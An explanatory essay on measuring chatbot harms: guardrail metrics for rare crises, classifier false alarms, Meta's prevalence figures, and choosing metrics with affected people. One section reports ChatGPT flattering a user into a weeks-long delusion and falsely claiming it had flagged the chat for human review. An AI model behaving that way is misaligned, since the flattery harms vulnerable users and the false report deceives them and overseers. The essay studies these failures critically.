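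The trial shows how a team could get a significant rise in active days from a feature with no demonstrated benefit. Chatbots may still help people eat better. With fewer than 30 people per group, the trial could have missed a moderate benefit to diet or mood, and it used a small model that is now well out of date.

The methods for predicting long-run use could be applied to a benefit instead. The homework team could run a few six-month experiments and check which week-one measures predicted exam results at the end. If changes that raised the number of messages did not improve exam results, the team should stop treating messages as a proxy for learning. A few long experiments wouldn't provide enough data to build an elaborate index. But if the workshop's experience with usage carries over, it will be hard to find a better predictor than the short-run version of the target, which for an exam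 is how many problems pupils can already solve alone.

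## Can guardrail metrics catch harm to a small share of users?

OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT’s responses in sensitive conversations* (2025) estimates that about 0.07% of ChatGPT users in a given week show possible signs of psychosis or mania. The Decoder's *OpenAI tightens ChatGPT safeguards for mental health conversations* puts this at about 560,000 people, based on the roughly 800 million weekly users ChatGPT had at the time. The estimate doesn't show that ChatGPT made any of them ill, since people with psychosis use chatbots too. But before launching a new model, a company needs to know whether the model will raise this rate, and averages over all users are unlikely to reveal that.

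### Why averages hide severe cases

Suppose a new version of a chatbot raises the rate by half, from 0.07% to 0.105%. Each additional person affected would have rated the product 4 out of 5 but now rates it 1. The average rating falls by 0.00035 × 3, or about 0.001 points. If ratings have a standard deviation of one point, the team would need about 15 million ratings in each group to detect the drop reliably. If the new version also raises everyone else's average rating by 0.01 points, the overall average goes up.

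Usage averages can be even more misleading, because a person in crisis may raise them. *An ex-OpenAI researcher's study of a million-word ChatGPT conversation* (Nolan, 2025) describes the case of Allan Brooks, a Canadian small-business owner with no history of mental illness. Over about three weeks in May 2025, ChatGPT convinced him that he had discovered a powerful new kind of mathematics and that the fate of the world depended on him. He spent more than 300 hours in the conversation, about 14 hours a day. Measured by messages, time or active days, he was one of ChatGPT's most active users.

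Brooks recovered, but others have not. Stanford HAI's *AI's Delusional Spirals and What to Do About Them* reports that researchers who studied such spirals found ruined relationships and careers, and that one participant died by suicide.

### Counting cases in an A/B test

A team has a much better chance of noticing the rise if it counts the affected people in each group. When events are rare, chance alone typically makes two counts differ by about the square root of their sum. With 14 cases in one group and 21 in the other, that is √35, or about 6, so a difference of 7 could easily be due to chance.

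| Users in each group | Cases at 0.07% | Cases at 0.105% | Typical difference due to chance | Probability of a significant result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20,000 | 14 | 21 | 6 | 22% |
| 100,000 | 70 | 105 | 13 | 75% |
| 1,000,000 | 700 | 1,050 | 42 | Nearly 100% |

With 100,000 users in each group, the test will usually detect the rise, but only if someone counts the affected users, because 35 additional people are too few to noticeably change any average.

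A guardrail whose non-inferiority margin tolerates a rise of up to 50% needs about 71,000 users in each group for a harmless change to pass 80% of the time. With a 10% margin, it needs about 1.8 million in each group. A company with ChatGPT's audience can run a test that size. A start-up with 50,000 users can't, so it has to rely mainly on tests without live users.

Short tests can also miss harm that builds up over weeks. *Man vs. Machine* (Milton, 2026) reports that Brooks's conversation began on 6 May, a week after OpenAI had withdrawn its most flattering version of GPT-4o. A seven-day test would have covered only the first third of his experience. A long-running holdout group is better suited to detecting this kind of harm.

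### Defining and detecting distress

A team has to define cases before it can count them. OpenAI writes detailed guides, which it calls taxonomies, that describe the signs of a sensitive conversation and the qualities of good and bad replies. For emotional reliance, the guide has to distinguish healthy use from an exclusive attachment that damages someone's relationships, wellbeing or obligations. Outside clinicians review the definitions. More than 170 psychiatrists, psychologists and primary care practitioners contributed to the work published in October 2025, some by writing ideal replies and others by rating the model's replies.

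In OpenAI's reviews, clinicians agreed on whether a reply was desirable 71% to 77% of the time. Two clinicians guessing at random would agree 50% of the time if each rated half the replies undesirable. The clinicians' judgements are therefore informative, but a metric built on them can't be more precise than they are.

A classifier, usually a language model with instructions, then applies the definition to far more conversations than clinicians could read. It needs the whole conversation, because a message such as "I missed you" could be a joke or a sign of dependence. *Response and Prompt Evaluation to Prevent Parasocial Relationships with Chatbots* (2025) proposes a classifier for one-sided emotional attachment. A model judges each user message and each reply in the context of everything before it, and repeats the judgement in independent passes. A team could reduce false alarms by requiring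 every pass to agree, but it would miss more real cases.

Prepared test conversations make up for the shortage of cases among live users. OpenAI runs more than 1,000 difficult conversations in each area through a model before releasing it. If bad replies rise from 80 to 120 in 1,000 such conversations, the difference is three times its standard error. Detecting a 50% rise among live users takes a hundred times as many people, and the new version may harm some of them.

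But test dialogues cover only the failures that someone thought to include, and short ones miss problems that develop slowly. OpenAI has added long conversations to its tests and estimates that its October 2025 models stayed over 95% reliable in them. SoftwareSeni's *Chatbot Safety Engineering* summarises a preprint from CUNY and King's College London that tested five chatbots, since overtaken by newer models, on delusional conversations. GPT-4o, Grok 4.1 Fast and Gemini 3 Pro became riskier as the conversation went on, while GPT-5.2 Instant and Claude Opus 4.5 became more protective. A team that tested only the opening messages would have missed this difference.

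### OpenAI's published figures

OpenAI reported how common each problem was in October 2025 and how much an updated GPT-5 had improved its replies.

| Area | Users per week | Messages | Fewer bad replies in live traffic, compared with August's GPT-5 | Fewer bad replies in clinicians' ratings, compared with GPT-4o |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Psychosis or mania | 0.07% | 0.01% | 65% | 39% |
| Suicide and self-harm | 0.15% | 0.05% | 65% | 52% |
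| Emotional reliance | 0.15% | 0.03% | About 80% | 42% |

All the measures improved, so a real improvement is likely, but the size of the improvement differs between them. On the prepared mental-health conversations, an automated grader flagged about 90% fewer bad replies from the new model than from the August model. Clinicians found 39% fewer, but they were comparing the new model with GPT-4o, so the two figures aren't directly comparable. The gap may also exist because clinicians notice faults that the grader misses.

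OpenAI reported improvements in ChatGPT's replies but did not report whether users fared better. A good reply to someone who believes aircraft are stealing their thoughts is valuable, but it doesn't show that the person got help.

GPT-5.1 Instant and GPT-5.5 Instant later scored lower on the emotional-reliance test. OpenAI warns that later estimates of how common the problems are may not be comparable with earlier ones as its methods change, so outsiders will find it harder to track them. An A/B test avoids this difficulty because the team can apply the same classifier to both groups at the same time.

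### False alarms at low rates

If a problem is rare enough, even an accurate classifier mostly flags people who don't have it. Suppose 150 of 100,000 users (0.15%) are in distress, and a classifier flags 90% of them (its sensitivity) and leaves 99% of other users unflagged (its specificity). It would flag 135 users who are in distress and about 1,000 who aren't.

| | In distress | Not in distress | Total |
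|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 135 | 998 | 1,133 |
| Not flagged | 15 | 98,852 | 98,867 |

Only 12% of the flagged users are real cases. OpenAI compares this to testing for a disease that affects one in 10,000 people, and says it has to tolerate some false positives to find a useful share of the real cases.

The false alarms also make the metric less sensitive in an A/B test. If a new version raises the true rate by half, the number of real cases rises from 150 to 225, which would be easy to detect with 100,000 users per group. But the number of flagged users rises only from 1,133 to 1,200. That difference of 67 is not much larger than the difference of about 48 that chance typically produces, so a dashboard of flagged users would probably show no significant change.

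Clinicians could check the roughly 2,300 flagged conversations without knowing which version produced them. If they identified the real cases correctly, the comparison would be 135 cases against about 202, and the rise would be obvious again. The check would also help if a new model's warmer writing style set off the classifier more often, although its users were no worse off. The company would need a sound legal and ethical basis for letting people read such private conversations.

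### Classifiers and Allan Brooks's conversation

Adler (2025), a former safety researcher at OpenAI, analysed the full transcript of Brooks's conversation, with his permission, in *Practical tips for reducing chatbot psychosis*. He used classifiers that OpenAI and the MIT Media Lab had published in March 2025, two months before the conversation. According to Zeff (2025), in *Ex-OpenAI researcher dissects one of ChatGPT’s delusional spirals*, the classifiers marked more than 85% of ChatGPT's messages in a sample of 200 messages as showing "unwavering agreement" and more than 90% as affirming Brooks's uniqueness.

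Those percentages would be more informative alongside the rates for ordinary conversations. A classifier that found unwavering agreement in most chats would be poor at identifying the harmful ones. Still, a pattern this consistent in a conversation that took up 14 hours a day should have been fairly easy to detect.

Adler ran the classifiers afterward, and Zeff writes that it's unclear whether OpenAI was running any on live conversations at the time. Adler told Nolan that the signal was "disconnected from the rest of the safety loop". The scores made no difference to Brooks, either because OpenAI never computed them or because it didn't act on them.

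Brooks's own reports didn't help either. When he asked ChatGPT to report the conversation, it falsely told him that it had marked the conversation for human review. He then wrote to OpenAI's support team about the severe psychological impact on him. The first personal reply explained how to change the name ChatGPT called him, and a later one encouraged him to click thumbs-down on bad responses. Three weeks of delusion would then have appeared in the feedback data as only a few clicks. Brooks broke free of the delusion with help from Google's Gemini chatbot and is now suing OpenAI.

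A measure protects people only if specific results lead to specific actions, and those actions must suit the classifier's error rate. At 800 million weekly users, the classifier in the example would flag about 9 million people a week, 8 million of them wrongly. If each case took five minutes to review, the company would need almost 19,000 full-time reviewers. It could reasonably respond to every flag with a mild measure, such as a reminder to take a break or a switch to a more careful model, both of which OpenAI now uses. Suspending every flagged account would mostly punish people flagged by mistake. A launch decision requires fewer reviews. A few clinicians could review 2,300 conversations in about a week, and the company could then hold back the new version if necessary.

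### Meta's prevalence figures and its user survey

A company can also miss harm by measuring the wrong thing. *Our Approach to Addressing Bullying and Harassment* (Davis and Bhattacharyya, 2021) reported that bullying and harassment made up 0.05% to 0.06% of content views on Instagram in the third quarter of 2021. Meta, which owns Instagram, calls this measure prevalence. That summer, Instagram also asked a random sample of users about 22 kinds of bad experience. Of those who responded, 51.6% had had at least one in the past seven days, according to internal slides that became public through a court case (Instagram, 2024).

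The 51.6% includes people who saw too many advertisements or had the app crash, so it isn't a rate of serious harm. It also leaves some experiences out, since each person answered questions about only five of the 22. Bullying alone is a fairer comparison. Among 13- to 15-year-olds, 14.4% of boys and 8.6% of girls said they had been bullied in the past week.

Part of the gap arises because prevalence is a share of views, while the survey result is a share of people. Suppose 0.055% of the posts and comments people see are bullying, spread evenly among users. Someone who sees 1,000 posts and comments a week then has a 42% chance (1 − 0.99945¹⁰⁰⁰) of seeing at least one that is bullying. A tiny prevalence can therefore be accurate even if the experience is common. Prevalence also gives little weight to an attack that only its target sees, since that may count as a single view. Of the people who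 reported unwanted sexual advances in the survey, 68.6% said the advances came in private messages or chats.

The definitions differ too. Prevalence covers only content that breaks Meta's rules. Davis and Bhattacharyya acknowledge that, for bullying, it also leaves out anything Meta could identify only with more information, such as a report from the target. *Internal Instagram and Facebook Documents* (Bejar, 2023) includes an email Bejar sent to Mark Zuckerberg in October 2021, while working as a consultant at Instagram. His 16-year-old daughter had posted about cars, and someone had commented "Get back to the kitchen". The comment upset her deeply but was nowhere near breaking the rules. Bejar wrote that the company didn't know how much of the content that people experienced as harassment, racism or misinformation broke its rules.

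Meta's main objection is to surveys in general. Adam Mosseri, the head of Instagram, called self-reported surveys "notoriously problematic" in a 2025 deposition, according to Claims Journal's *Meta Survey Found 19% of Young Teens on Instagram Report Unwanted Nude* (2026). Survey figures can certainly mislead. For example, Bejar's email said that 21.8% of 13- to 15-year-olds had been bullied in the past week. He later explained that this was a percentage of those who had had some bad experience that week, so it overstated the rate among all users of that age.

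But Instagram had accounted for some of the usual problems with surveys. People could answer "Yes, but more than 7 days ago", which Meta's researchers used to keep older experiences out of the weekly figure. Instagram also surveyed a holdout group to compare with people who had the current version, and faulty memories should affect both groups about equally. Compared with the holdout group, fewer people with the current version had seen violent images that bothered them, but more had concerns about how Instagram used their data. Prevalence could not have revealed those privacy concerns, because it only measures content.

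The survey was still too small to detect the rarest harms. Instagram chose the sample size to detect a difference of one percentage point, which is 14 times the rate of possible psychosis or mania that OpenAI estimated.

Meta still publishes prevalence. Its *Community Standards Enforcement Report* (2026) gives the increase in violent and graphic content on Instagram as 0.05%, from 0.09–0.10% of views to 0.14–0.15%. That is a relative rise of about 50% in two quarters, which Meta attributes to real-world events.

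New Mexico sued Meta over child safety, and its complaint raised concerns about the prevalence metric, among many other things, according to Digital Policy Alert's *Jury ordered Meta Platforms to pay USD 375 million in civil penalties*. In March 2026, a jury found 75,000 violations of the state's Unfair Practices Act and set a penalty of $5,000 for each, according to the First Judicial District Court's *Final FOFCOL and Judgment of the Court* (2026). Lee reports in *Jury finds Meta’s platforms are harmful to children* that the jurors considered a long list of statements and alleged omissions. The verdict therefore doesn't establish that the metric itself was deceptive.

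### The last 0.1% of GPT-4o users

Small percentages can also hide how much something matters to people who aren't ill. On 29 January 2026, OpenAI (2026) announced that it would remove GPT-4o from ChatGPT on 13 February. It said that newer models now offered more of the warmth people had liked, and that only 0.1% of users still chose GPT-4o each day. Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026), in *Panicked about losing GPT-4o, some ChatGPT users are building DIY versions*, estimated that this was about 100,000 people, assuming 100 million daily users.

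The 0.1% figure probably understates how popular GPT-4o was among people who could use it. When OpenAI brought the model back in August 2025, after protests over an earlier attempt to retire it, only paying customers could use it. If one user in twenty paid, 0.1% of all users would be 2% of those who had the choice. The daily figure also misses anyone who used the model only a few times a week.

A usage share also doesn't distinguish a mild habit from a close attachment. Some users tried to build their own copies of GPT-4o. Stephanie Johnson, a clinical psychologist, told Quiroz-Gutierrez that some users might grieve for the model as they would for a friend, and that socially isolated people may have benefited from practising their social skills with it.

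Retiring the model may still have been right. GPT-4o had misled Brooks, and the warmth people missed is hard to separate from the agreeableness that harmed him. OpenAI had also listened to these users when it designed GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.2. But the 0.1% figure shows only that few people would lose something, not how much each would lose. A short survey of the remaining users could have shown whether 15 days' notice was enough and who might need help with the change.

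### How much weight should rare cases get?

A company can't let its rarest cases determine every decision. Among 800 million people, some will be in crisis every week whichever model they use, and a rule against launching anything that might be followed by a tragedy would also block improvements that help people in distress. Caution has downsides for everyone else too. In the announcement about GPT-4o, OpenAI promised to address unnecessary refusals and "overly cautious or preachy responses".

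Some tragedies are inevitable in a product with hundreds of millions of users, which is a good reason not to demand zero cases. But a guardrail metric only limits the increase, and small increases matter at that scale. With 800 million weekly users, a rise from 0.07% to 0.105% would affect 280,000 more people a week.

Reporting results separately for different groups of users helps reveal harm that is concentrated in some of them. In Instagram's survey, 27.4% of girls aged 13 to 15 said they had felt worse about themselves in the past week because of other people's posts, compared with 14.6% of boys that age. An overall average would have hidden this difference. But results from small groups are unreliable, and the survey reached only nine people it classed as established creators. Checking more groups also produces more false alarms, just as adding success metrics does.

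Analyzing heavy users separately in an existing test doesn't add cases. Suppose the 1,000 heaviest users in each group of 20,000 account for 10 of the 14 cases and all 7 of the additional ones. The comparison is then 10 against 17, which could still be due to chance. Testing 20,000 heavy users in each group would give a clear result, 200 against 340, but it would deliberately expose the people most at risk to possible harm. The team should run prepared dialogues before the live test and stop that test early if cases start to rise.

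Severity weighting can make a few terrible experiences count for more than many irritating ones. Instagram ranked problems by how many people had them multiplied by how often they occurred, which moved excessive political posts from 12th place to 7th. Seeing too many advertisements came first because the ranking didn't account for severity. Meta's longer-running survey of bad experiences also asked how intense they were, which is closer to what a severity weight should reflect.

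Suppose a change reduces the share of users annoyed by advertisements from 30% to 29% but raises the share in a severe crisis, such as a psychotic episode, from 0.07% to 0.105%. If a user in crisis counts *w* times as much as an annoyed user, the change does net harm when 0.035*w* is greater than 1, or when *w* is above about 29. Few people would consider 29 annoyed users worse than one psychotic episode, so by this measure the change should not launch.

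A large weight magnifies noise as well as harm. In a test with 20,000 users per group, chance typically shifts the difference in the crisis rate by about 0.03 percentage points. With a weight of 1,000, that shift moves the combined score by 30 points, far more than the one-point gain from less annoying advertisements. A weighted sum also lets enough small gains offset any number of crises. It is safer to use the weights to decide which problems to work on first, and to give the crisis rate its own limit that applies regardless of improvements elsewhere.

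## How can a team choose metrics with the people affected?

A larger A/B test can't show whether one psychotic episode outweighs 29 annoyed users, because that is a question of values. Every metric involves such judgements. By counting messages, the homework team treated what happens in the chat as more important than what happens in the exam, probably without discussing it. Product teams usually make these judgements alone, but they can make them with pupils, teachers and others who live with the results.

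### Whose experience counts

In the sociotechnical view, an AI system's effects depend on the people, organisations and settings around it as well as on the software. The same AI tutor may help a pupil whose teacher goes over the working afterwards and hold back a pupil who only has to hand in answers. It also affects people who never use it, such as a teacher who can no longer tell from homework what the class has understood.

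A metric that covers only users leaves out other people the product affects. *Measuring the right thing* (Buijsman and Veluwenkamp, 2025) describes how navigation apps shortened individual drivers' journeys partly by sending them down local roads. Residential traffic rose sharply, average journeys got longer, and it took years for anyone to deal with the problem. A count of satisfied drivers doesn't include the residents who had to live with the extra traffic.

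*Beyond the Interface* (Mafi, Maleki and colleagues, 2026) takes a sociotechnical view of a video-surveillance system that alerts staff to unusual behaviour. The researchers drew on focus groups and interviews in universities, police forces, detention facilities and shops, and divided what people said into 269 separate points. Participants worried about false alarms, privacy, legal consequences and who would control the settings. In response, the researchers proposed measuring error rates, response time, the effort of adapting the system to a new site, and trust, as scored by a questionnaire. A usability test of the screen alone would have missed most of these concerns, since a guard may find the screen clear and still spend the evening dismissing false alarms.

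But Mafi and colleagues list security staff, business owners and police as groups, and leave out the shoppers and detainees who appear on camera. On a test set, 11 of the system's 41 alerts were false. A false alert makes a guard watch a short clip needlessly, but it could also lead to an accusation against the person in the clip. Shoppers might have asked for a different metric, such as the number of people staff wrongly approach.

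*De-centering the (Traditional) User* (2025) recommends that, before choosing metrics, a team identify everyone a recommender system affects, including third parties, and what they want from it. Groups can want different things. A music service that suits listeners better may be worse for most musicians, and the team can't weigh these effects against each other unless it measures both.

### From a concept to a number

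*Measurement and Fairness* (Jacobs and Wallach, 2019) argues that many harms from algorithms come from a mismatch between what a team wants to know and what it measures. The paper borrows a method from the social sciences for studying things nobody can observe directly, such as social status or a teacher's effectiveness. Researchers infer these from things they can observe, and must state and test the assumptions behind the inference.

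Their clearest example is software that picks patients in the United States for extra care. It is meant to find those with the greatest needs, but many versions predict costs instead. Black patients had lower past costs than white patients with comparable needs because they had less access to care. In one version, only 18% of the patients selected were Black, although one would expect a high share given the country's racial disparities in health.

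Wallach, Desai and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating Generative AI Systems Is a Social Science Measurement Challenge*, apply this method to generative AI and separate four levels. The homework team could use them to measure whether pupils become independent:

1. The background concept is everything people might mean by independence, such as starting without help, choosing a method, noticing mistakes and knowing when to ask.
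2. The systematised concept is an explicit definition. For example, a pupil is independent in a topic if they can solve an unseen problem without help a week after a tutoring session.
3. The instrument is the procedure that produces the number. The app closes the chat, sets one problem from a fixed bank and accepts one answer.
4. The measurement is the result, such as 60% of pupils.

Wallach and colleagues say that AI researchers often jump from the first level to the third. For example, two widely used tests of stereotyping used only a broad definition of a stereotype, so the crowdworkers who helped build them had to decide for themselves whether a factually true generalisation counted as one.

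Skipping the definition also shuts people out of the discussion, because most parents and teachers can question a written definition but few can question a scoring script. A teacher might object that a pupil can solve an unseen problem by imitating a method without understanding it, so the definition should include explaining the answer. A pupil might point out that closing the chat doesn't stop anyone from opening another chatbot on their phone. In that case the definition could stay as it is, but the team would need a better way to measure it.

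### Checking construct validity

Construct validity is how well a measure captures the concept it is said to measure. Jacobs and Wallach treat it as a matter of degree that takes several kinds of evidence to establish. They also look at reliability, which is whether repeated measurements agree when what is being measured hasn't changed. A statistical model of teacher effectiveness gave one respected New York teacher with over 26 years' experience a score of 6 out of 100 one year and 96 the next, though his teaching is very unlikely to have changed that much.

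The table lists the main kinds of validity, with examples from the two papers and a check the homework team could run on its measure of independence.

| Kind of validity | Question | Published example | Check for the homework tutor |
|---|---|---|---|
| Face | Does it look reasonable? | A colleague notices that a list of demeaning language leaves out common slurs | Do teachers find the problems sensible? |
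| Content | Does it cover the whole concept and nothing else? | Counting arrests as crimes includes false arrests and misses crimes that lead to no arrest | Do the problems require choosing a method, or only repeating one? |
| Convergent | Does it agree with sound measures of the same thing? | A teacher with a low model score had excellent reviews from her principal, colleagues and pupils' parents | Do results match a supervised class test? |
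| Discriminant | Does it pick up something else? | Predicted care costs partly reflected access to care, and so race | Do slow readers fail problems whose maths they can do? |
| Predictive | Does it predict related outcomes? | Black and white patients with similar predicted costs were not equally healthy | Does it predict exam marks? |
| Hypothesis | Does it fit what researchers already know? | Income as a measure of social status mostly fits the link between status and health, but not for wealthy students with low incomes | Do pupils do better after more unaided practice? |
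| Consequential | What happens when people use it? | A filter for demeaning text may block people from the targeted groups who want help writing about their own lives | Will the team train the tutor to drill the problems in the bank? |

The message count's convergent validity as a measure of learning is already doubtful, because in Khan Academy's experiment, turns per conversation rose while cognitive engagement fell.

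Agreement between two measures is weak evidence if both have the same flaw. Jacobs and Wallach point out that two models will tend to agree if both count arrests as crimes. A team that checks one language model's satisfaction scores against another's may be making the same mistake. Wallach and colleagues add that a team has to recheck a measure in each new setting, even if it worked in the last one.

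### Giving reasons for a metric

An impact assessment is a study of what a system does, or may do, to people and their surroundings. Buijsman and Veluwenkamp argue that assessors have to justify their metrics as well as report accurate numbers. Listing every available metric doesn't remove the need to choose, because somebody still has to decide whether a mix of good and bad results is acceptable.

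Loans are one example. A lender could try to approve applicants from two groups at equal rates, or to make equally few mistaken approvals in each. In nearly all cases, it can't satisfy all such fairness measures at once. In simulations, equal approval rates could harm the disadvantaged group, because some members got loans they couldn't repay, and defaulting left them worse off than a refusal would have. Equal rates of mistaken approval avoided this. That gives the lender a reason to prefer the second measure, and a borrower could understand and dispute that reason.

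Buijsman and Veluwenkamp propose that a team first ask what a concept is for in its setting and pick an interpretation that serves that purpose. The team then breaks the interpretation into attributes and weights them to form a metric. For a tutoring product, "helpful" could mean that the pupil gets the homework done tonight or that the pupil can do without the tutor by spring. A school paying for better maths has good reason to choose the second, but a tired pupil may sincerely prefer the first. The procedure can therefore expose a disagreement about purpose without settling it.

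In *Reliance on Metrics is a Fundamental Challenge for AI*, Thomas and Uminsky (2020) propose using several metrics together, combining them with qualitative accounts, and involving a range of people, including those the system will affect most. Several metrics are harder to game than one. The law firm Clifford Chance, for example, replaced billable hours with seven criteria for awarding bonuses, including mentoring and quality of work.

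An example from English hospitals in the 2000s makes a strong case for listening to the people affected. The hospitals had targets for waiting times in emergency departments. Officially, 90% of patients waited less than four hours, but only 69% said so when surveyed. Some hospitals kept patients queuing in ambulances, or put stretchers in hallways and called them beds. Patients may misremember how long they waited, but a gap of 21 percentage points would be a good reason to investigate.

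Thomas and Uminsky warn against combining several metrics into one score, but Buijsman and Veluwenkamp's second step produces a composite. For the tutor, separate metrics are safer wherever a loss matters in itself, because a rise in homework completed could offset a fall in independence in a weighted score. However, each additional guardrail makes it harder for a harmless change to pass. In *Results-Actionability Gap* (2026), an interview study of 19 practitioners, AI product teams responded to uncertainty by choosing fewer metrics, the ones they could act on.

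### Interviews, diaries, expert tests and workshops

The practitioners in *Results-Actionability Gap* drew their quality criteria from user feedback sessions, developers' observations, discussions with stakeholders and advice from domain experts. One of them found examples more useful than scores, because the aim was to find "where was the specific experience that was subpar and what made it subpar". An interviewer can find such experiences by asking a pupil to go through last night's homework step by step instead of asking whether the tutor is good.

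A few interviews are enough to find common problems but not rare ones. If a problem affects 10% of pupils, 15 randomly chosen interviewees will include at least one of them 79% of the time (1 − 0.9¹⁵). If it affects 1%, the chance is 14%. Fifteen interviews also give little information about how common a problem is, so the team needs a survey or log data to measure that.

In a diary study, people write short entries over days or weeks. The homework team could ask 20 pupils to note each evening what they tried before opening the tutor, and each morning whether they still understood the answer. This can record effects that appear after the chat has ended, which a thumbs-up button can't. Keeping a diary takes effort, so the least organised pupils will probably drop out. Pupils who have to write down that they asked for help before trying the problem themselves may also start to ask less.

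Domain experts can test a product before pupils see it. In Google's evaluation of its tutoring model, *LearnLM* (2024), experts played particular learners and talked to pairs of AI tutors, so Google could compare the tutors on the same scenarios. Teachers also need to know that a tutor will follow an instruction such as "do not give away the answer" when a pupil tries to get round it. Role-play is a good way to test that, but it may not show how well a tutor helps a pupil who is confused by fractions, because the expert playing the pupil already understands them.

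Experts can also help write the criteria, though the task can confuse them. *Key Considerations for Domain Expert Involvement in LLM Design and Evaluation* (2026) is an ethnographic study of a team that asked domain experts to help write criteria for one language model to use when judging a chatbot. The experts often struggled to separate judging the chatbot from judging the criteria. One said it took a while to realise which they were doing, and another wanted to see the criteria beforehand. Sending the material in advance, with one worked example, would probably have prevented much of the confusion.

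Microsoft's product teams brainstorm what quality means for a new AI feature, according to *Beyond the Comfort Zone* (2024). For AI-written slides, one team combined counts of bullet points and sentence length with judgements of whether the content was grounded in the source. Among respondents, 54.4% had mixed the two kinds of measure, and nearly all of them were satisfied with the practice. A team can also easily include a user or two in a brainstorming session, because nobody has built anything yet.

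Community workshops bring in people from outside the company. *Reality Check* (2025) recommends such contact throughout a project, to find harms before launch and to notice gradual decline afterwards. It cites a workbook from the Alan Turing Institute, Britain's national institute for data science and AI, that starts by identifying the groups the system is most likely to harm. *Towards Responsible Development of Generative AI for Education* (2024) mentions workshops that Google held with teachers and learners for its tutoring work. For the homework tutor, pupils and teachers should probably meet separately at first, since few pupils will describe how they cheat if a teacher is present.

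### Anthropic's 81,000 interviews

In December 2025, Anthropic invited everyone with a Claude.ai account to talk to an AI interviewer, a version of Claude instructed to conduct interviews. Within a week, 80,508 people from 159 countries took part in 70 languages, according to Anthropic's *What 81,000 people want from AI*. Anthropic had first tried the tool with 1,250 professionals.

Anthropic describes three stages. Researchers set the goals, and Claude drafts an interview guide for them to revise. Claude then asks the core questions and follow-up questions based on each answer. Finally, Claude sorts the answers into themes and picks out quotations, and researchers check and interpret the results.

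Many people interviewed first said they wanted to be more productive, but when the interviewer asked what that would make possible, they talked about time with their families. Half the participants mentioned saving time, while 18% worried that the productivity was illusory. One freelance engineer in France said the ratio of work to rest hadn't changed at all. A team that counts completed tasks would consider that engineer a success and miss the problem unless it also asked what time they stopped work.

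The findings about learning apply to the homework tutor. About 30% of participants had experienced or seen a benefit for learning, and 8% had seen signs of "cognitive atrophy", such as lost skills or weaker thinking. Among students, 16% had seen such signs, as had 24% of teachers, presumably in their pupils. A team that interviewed only pupils might therefore underestimate the problem. Among tradespeople, 45% reported learning benefits and only 4% reported atrophy. Anthropic suggests that AI helps most when people choose to learn, which is often not the case with homework.

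The percentages aren't reliable estimates for all users, because participants were active Claude users who volunteered and the interviewer asked about their hopes before their concerns. Anthropic acknowledges both limits. The percentages also count a theme only when a participant brings it up, and many people who have lost a skill may not think to mention it. No single setting would satisfy everyone, since 11.7% worried that AI is too restricted and 10.8% worried that it is too agreeable or permissive.

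Cotter, De and Kumar (2026) object in *Qualitative Researchers Point Out The Limitations of AI’s Contributions* that the tool collects qualitative data without doing qualitative inquiry. A human interviewer's background affects what people will say. Someone who grew up poor, for instance, may talk more freely about debt to a person with a similar history. Good researchers also consider how their own position influences the results and explain this to readers. An AI interviewer has no life history and, they argue, can't reflect in this way.

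Cotter and colleagues' argument is strongest where a team needs to understand why people feel as they do. Anthropic's study also has a more practical problem, because Claude conducted the interviews, classified the answers, and was the product many participants used. Cotter and colleagues are less persuasive when they play down the tool's flexibility, since it does adapt its follow-up questions. Interviewing many people also makes rare experiences easier to find. If an experience affects 0.07% of users, 80,508 randomly chosen interviewees would include about 56 of them, whereas 15 would almost certainly include none. A team could sensibly use AI interviews to find unusual experiences, then have a human researcher talk to some of the people who reported them.

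Anthropic followed the interviews with a study of users' wellbeing, published in December 2026. It also says the interviews help shape how it builds Claude, but its summary gives no example of a launch metric that changed because of them.

### When affected people set the criteria

Two experiments on credit decisions did more than ask people for their opinions. In *I think this is fair* (Luo, Nakao and colleagues, 2025), 30 people without AI expertise took the role of experts who check whether a lending model is fair. In individual sessions of nearly two hours, they used a prototype tool to explore data on loan applicants. They decided which of 20 features to protect, chose a fairness metric for each protected feature, and set a limit on how much unfairness they would accept. The researchers analysed only 26 of the participants because the other four had thought about how the model should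 work instead of whether its results were fair.

| Decision | Usual expert practice | What participants did |
|---|---|---|
| Features to protect | Age, gender and foreign-worker status | Chose six on average; 15 of 26 included whether the applicant had a telephone |
| Metric | Often equal approval rates between groups | Nobody chose equal approval rates |
| Use across features | Often the same metric for all | 20 of 26 used different metrics for different features |
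| Tolerated unfairness | Often 10% or 20% | Averages of about 3% to 6% for common choices |

The participants' favourite metric was counterfactual fairness, which checks whether a decision would stay the same if only one feature, such as age, were different. Ten of the 26 changed their priorities after working with the metrics, so a quick poll at the start would have missed these changes.

No lender changed its model as a result, and the strict limits would be hard to apply. The test data covered only 200 applicants. Even if they were split evenly into two groups, each with a true approval rate of 70%, chance alone would typically shift the gap between the groups by about 6.5 points. A perfectly fair model would then exceed a 3-point limit nearly two-thirds of the time. A team that asks people how much unfairness they would tolerate also has to tell them how much data it would take to check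 that limit.

In a follow-up study, *Empowering Affected Individuals to Shape AI Fairness Assessments*, Luo, Ghanta and colleagues (2026) asked 18 people to describe fairness in their own words and then turn the description into something a computer could calculate. In sessions of about 95 minutes, participants could use existing metrics, combine them or invent new ones. When the tool couldn't express an idea, a researcher wrote the code during the session. One participant's metric was the chance that the model approves foreign workers who are good credit risks but have paid late in the past. Participants could also set rules for the process, such as requiring that gender have no influence. The researchers helped a good deal and showed everyone the standard metrics first, which may have steered some choices. Still, the study suggests that a lack of technical training is a poor reason to leave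 people out of choosing metrics.

An example from education is closer to the homework tutor. *Calibrating Trustworthiness* (2026) describes work with learning engineers who had been running "prompt tournaments" to compare instructions for a language model, without any metrics for trustworthiness. The engineers and researchers chose these metrics together and designed displays that mark where a response violates them. They then ran a preliminary test of how this affected a tournament's results. The marks let an evaluator argue about a particular sentence instead of a score. The engineers are practitioners, though, so pupils had no part in choosing what to measure.

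### What NIST asks for

The AI Risk Management Framework, published in 2023 by the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), gives companies voluntary guidance in four parts: govern, map, measure and manage. Under the guidance on measurement, companies should start with the most significant risks, document any that they can't or won't measure, and regularly check whether their metrics are still appropriate, taking account of errors and effects on communities.

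NIST also wants independent assessors, or internal experts who aren't the system's main developers, to take part in these assessments. It recommends that companies consult domain experts, users and affected communities, let people report problems and appeal against outcomes, and use those reports in their evaluations.

The request to document unmeasured risks is probably the most useful one for a product team. If the homework team doesn't measure whether pupils lose confidence, noting this in writing would keep people at the launch meeting from mistaking a lack of data for a lack of harm. The guidance on consultation is weaker because a company decides how much consultation is necessary based on the risk it will accept, and the framework doesn't give the people consulted a vote.

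### Cost, representation and power

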